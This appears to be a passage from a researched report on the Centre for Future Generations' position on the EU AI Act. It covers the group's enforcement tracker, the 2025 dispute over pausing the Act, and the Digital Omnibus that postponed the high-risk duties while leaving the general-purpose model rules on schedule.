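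CFG also runs a public *Enforcement Tracker*, which records measures taken by EU and national authorities under the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act on competition. It counts requests for information as well as fines and formal proceedings. By spring 2025 CFG had counted 86 actions under the Digital Services Act and 20 under the other three laws combined. That autumn it reported 23 actions over the previous six months and described AI Act enforcement as still mostly preparatory, which was to be expected because the Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

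The reviews that accompany the tracker also criticise parts of the Act. In spring 2025 CFG complained that the definition of systemic risk was unclear and that regulators lacked robust criteria for identifying such risks. A year later, *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) focused on the Act's exemption for military and national security uses. In it, CFG also noted reports that effective altruism, a movement whose members often give priority to catastrophic risks, had strong influence inside the AI Office. CFG expected critics to ask whether discrimination and surveillance were getting enough attention. Its own AI team had advised the Office in 2024 to prioritise the most compute-intensive models, which could raise the same question.

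The tracker can show only a limited amount about the AI Office because it covers only very large online platforms and search engines, and "gatekeepers", the companies that the Digital Markets Act singles out for their market power. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. A provider that runs no large platform would fall outside the tracker.

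## Where did it stand on delaying the rules?

CFG criticised the delay to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It has no known statement from summer 2025, when companies, governments and campaigners argued over whether to postpone the rules. They disagreed about the duties for general-purpose models, due to start in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, due to start in August 2026. The EU eventually postponed only the high-risk duties.

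### The request for a pause

At a ministerial meeting on 6 June 2025, Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, suggested a "stop-the-clock" law, which would postpone the dates on which parts of the AI Act applied without first changing their content. The EU had already done this with its rules on companies' sustainability, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, reports IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, was also open to a pause, though governments seemed likely to disagree about how far to change the rules.

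Nearly 50 heads of large European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter on 3 July, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties and the general-purpose duties, which were due to apply a month later.

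The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP. But Regnier also said that the Commission might give companies until the end of 2025 to put the Code into practice, and another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the package of amendments expected later in the year. The date for the general-purpose rules stood, but Virkkunen planned to decide by the end of August whether to postpone the high-risk duties, depending on whether their technical standards were ready.

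### Late standards, and who was to blame

The companies' best argument was that they could not prepare for rules that had not yet been fully explained. The Code was two months late, and the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that would turn the Act's broad high-risk requirements into specific steps. The signatories also complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they warned put Europe's AI ambitions at risk. Some opponents of delay accepted part of this. The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing by a funder of campaign groups, concedes that there is a "legitimate case" that the EU's technology laws are complex, overlapping and hard to comply with.

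This argument was much stronger for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models. The Code came out a week after the letter, and the Commission could not fine anyone under the general-purpose rules for another year. Regnier made a similar point to Euronews (Kroet, 2025, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). Mistral signed the Code even though it had asked for the pause, which suggests it did not need two more years to comply.

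Opponents replied on 9 July with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by 43 organisations and nine individual experts. They argued that industry representatives had mainly caused the slow progress on standards, so a delay would reward those responsible. They also feared that a pause could lead to a weaker Act. The Commission's first "simplification" package, on corporate sustainability, had greatly reduced the reach of the laws it was meant to simplify.

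The argument that large companies were to blame for slowing the standards is less persuasive than it looks. Even if they had, small companies that took no part in writing the standards would still have had to comply with the rules without them. The fear that a delay would lead to weaker rules had better support, because the company heads had asked for time to allow "further simplification" of the rules.

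In September 2025, 31 civil society organisations told Virkkunen that discussing a pause would encourage national governments to hesitate, according to MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025). Many governments were already late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called this a "vicious circle", according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. At a round table the group held that month, some governments still wanted to suspend the high-risk duties, but only through a "limited and targeted" pause. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, similarly thought a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

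### What CFG published about delay

The 43 organisations behind the July letter included The Future Society, another AI governance nonprofit, but not CFG. CFG's absence does not show that it supported a delay. The signatories opposed any reopening of the Act as well as any postponement, and CFG had called for amendments in 2024, so it could have disagreed with the letter and still wanted the rules to start on time.

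It is not known whether CFG signed the September joint letter or the June one from Hinton, Acemoglu and others. The Dutch organisation ALLAI announced in its *Open Letter* that its president had signed what appears to be the June letter, but no similar announcement by CFG is known. No CFG reply to the Commission's consultation on the Digital Omnibus has been found either, although CFG published its reply to a separate consultation on consumer protection online. Liberties, another campaign group, used its reply to the Omnibus consultation to reject a pause outright (*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*, 2025).

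The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is unlikely to have favoured delay. The best evidence is the autumn 2025 edition of *Enforcement spotlight*, finished after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus, in which CFG wrote that the Commission had "ultimately sided with industry". CFG counted the Commission's refusal in July to delay the rules among the signs that the EU was serious about enforcement, and treated its later reversal as evidence of how much power companies had. It also asked what might happen if the EU put the same effort into enforcing its existing laws and helping companies find capital and talent.

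CFG's two specific objections were to the uncertainty that the Omnibus proposal created. The Commission had proposed latest possible start dates for the high-risk duties but wanted the power to start them sooner once it judged the standards adequate, so companies would not know exactly when they had to comply. CFG also feared that the EU would fail to adopt the Omnibus before August 2026, in which case the original duties would start and the EU would later suspend them. A delay to a fixed date, adopted before August 2026, would have avoided both problems, but CFG did not say whether it would have accepted one.

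CFG also overstated what the companies had won when it wrote that the Omnibus would "ultimately deliver those delays anyway". The company heads had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose AI, which the Commission did not propose. This was the more important half of the request for an organisation mainly concerned with the most capable models. CFG also attributed the July letter to 52 organisations, apparently because it counted the nine individuals as organisations.

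CFG's publications from before the dispute suggest the same position. In spring 2025 it noted that a package planned for the end of the year might amend the AI Act, described the EU's digital rules as "under attack", and urged enforcers to plan to push back. But it was mainly concerned with American pressure over the rules for online platforms, and did not discuss the AI Act's timetable.

It is harder to tell where CFG's 2024 essay stood on a delay, because it contains complaints that supporters of a delay also made. CFG thought the high-risk requirements were too vague to act on. For example, one required people to "effectively" oversee a system while it is in use, and CFG found it far from evident what a company would have to do to comply. Many high-risk systems would come from small companies, which were badly placed to cope with legal uncertainty. Work on the standards had made very little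 progress, and people involved had told CFG privately that they feared the standards would be late and too abstract. CFG warned that without more effort on standards Europe was "sleepwalking towards AI irrelevance".

CFG wanted the EU to put more people and resources into writing the standards and, unlike the companies, did not ask for more time. For general-purpose models, it wanted extra duties added before the existing ones had started. A two-year pause would have left the next generation of models without binding EU duties until August 2027. CFG therefore almost certainly opposed a delay for general-purpose models. It probably also opposed the high-risk delay as the Commission proposed it, but given its complaints about the standards, it might have accepted a short, fixed postponement.

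### CFG's coalitions

CFG has since joined several coalitions, but none of them formed around the AI Act's timetable. CFG's *Strength in small numbers* (2026) describes its work with a European network on technological resilience and sovereignty, which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung coordinates. In March 2026, CFG became a founding member of the European Techno-Democracy Coalition, alongside companies such as Proton and Mastodon. It later joined the Democratic Tech Alliance, which had launched at the European Parliament that May.

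Some of CFG's partners had publicly opposed the delay. Access Now, a digital rights group in the Techno-Democracy Coalition, signed the letter of 9 July. This shows that CFG could work with opponents of delay, but not that it shared their view in 2025. CFG also wrote that open letters and public campaigns had become somewhat less effective as Brussels grew warier of regulation, and stressed the value of direct, trusted relationships with decision-makers. If it already thought so in July 2025, that might explain why it didn't sign the letter.

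### What the EU postponed

The Commission published the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It explained in the proposal that national governments had been slow to appoint authorities, and that companies still lacked standards, guidance and other tools for the high-risk duties. It argued that going ahead without them would raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) pointed out that the EU had to adopt the change before August 2026, and that many members of Parliament had already announced their opposition to the wider package.

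CFG thought negotiations would probably overrun, since Parliament had needed nine months just to agree its position on the sustainability package. This time the whole process took about seven months. Two parliamentary committees backed a postponement by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council had given final approval by 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

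| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The employment law network Ius Laboris lists the new high-risk dates from the agreed text. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report published after adoption, gives the same months. Parliament's committees had pressed for clear dates instead of the Commission's movable ones. The final law therefore addressed both of CFG's specific objections, while giving companies an extra 16 months for standalone systems and an extra year for those built into products.

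Opponents had been right that a delay would come with other changes. EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus deal* that the agreement went "far beyond technical changes" and weakened public transparency. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes more cosmetic than real and saying that Brussels has only gained time. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, had wanted the pause to lead to "real simplification" (*AI omnibus*, 2026).

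Reopening the Act also made it stricter in one respect. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the Omnibus added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It is not known to have added the outside testing that CFG wanted.

The timetable for the general-purpose AI rules did not change. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*, noted a short delay to a separate duty to watermark AI-generated content, but still expected regulators to gain their powers on 2 August 2026. Regulators did gain them that day, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. The Commission can now restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a provider for refusing a request for information.
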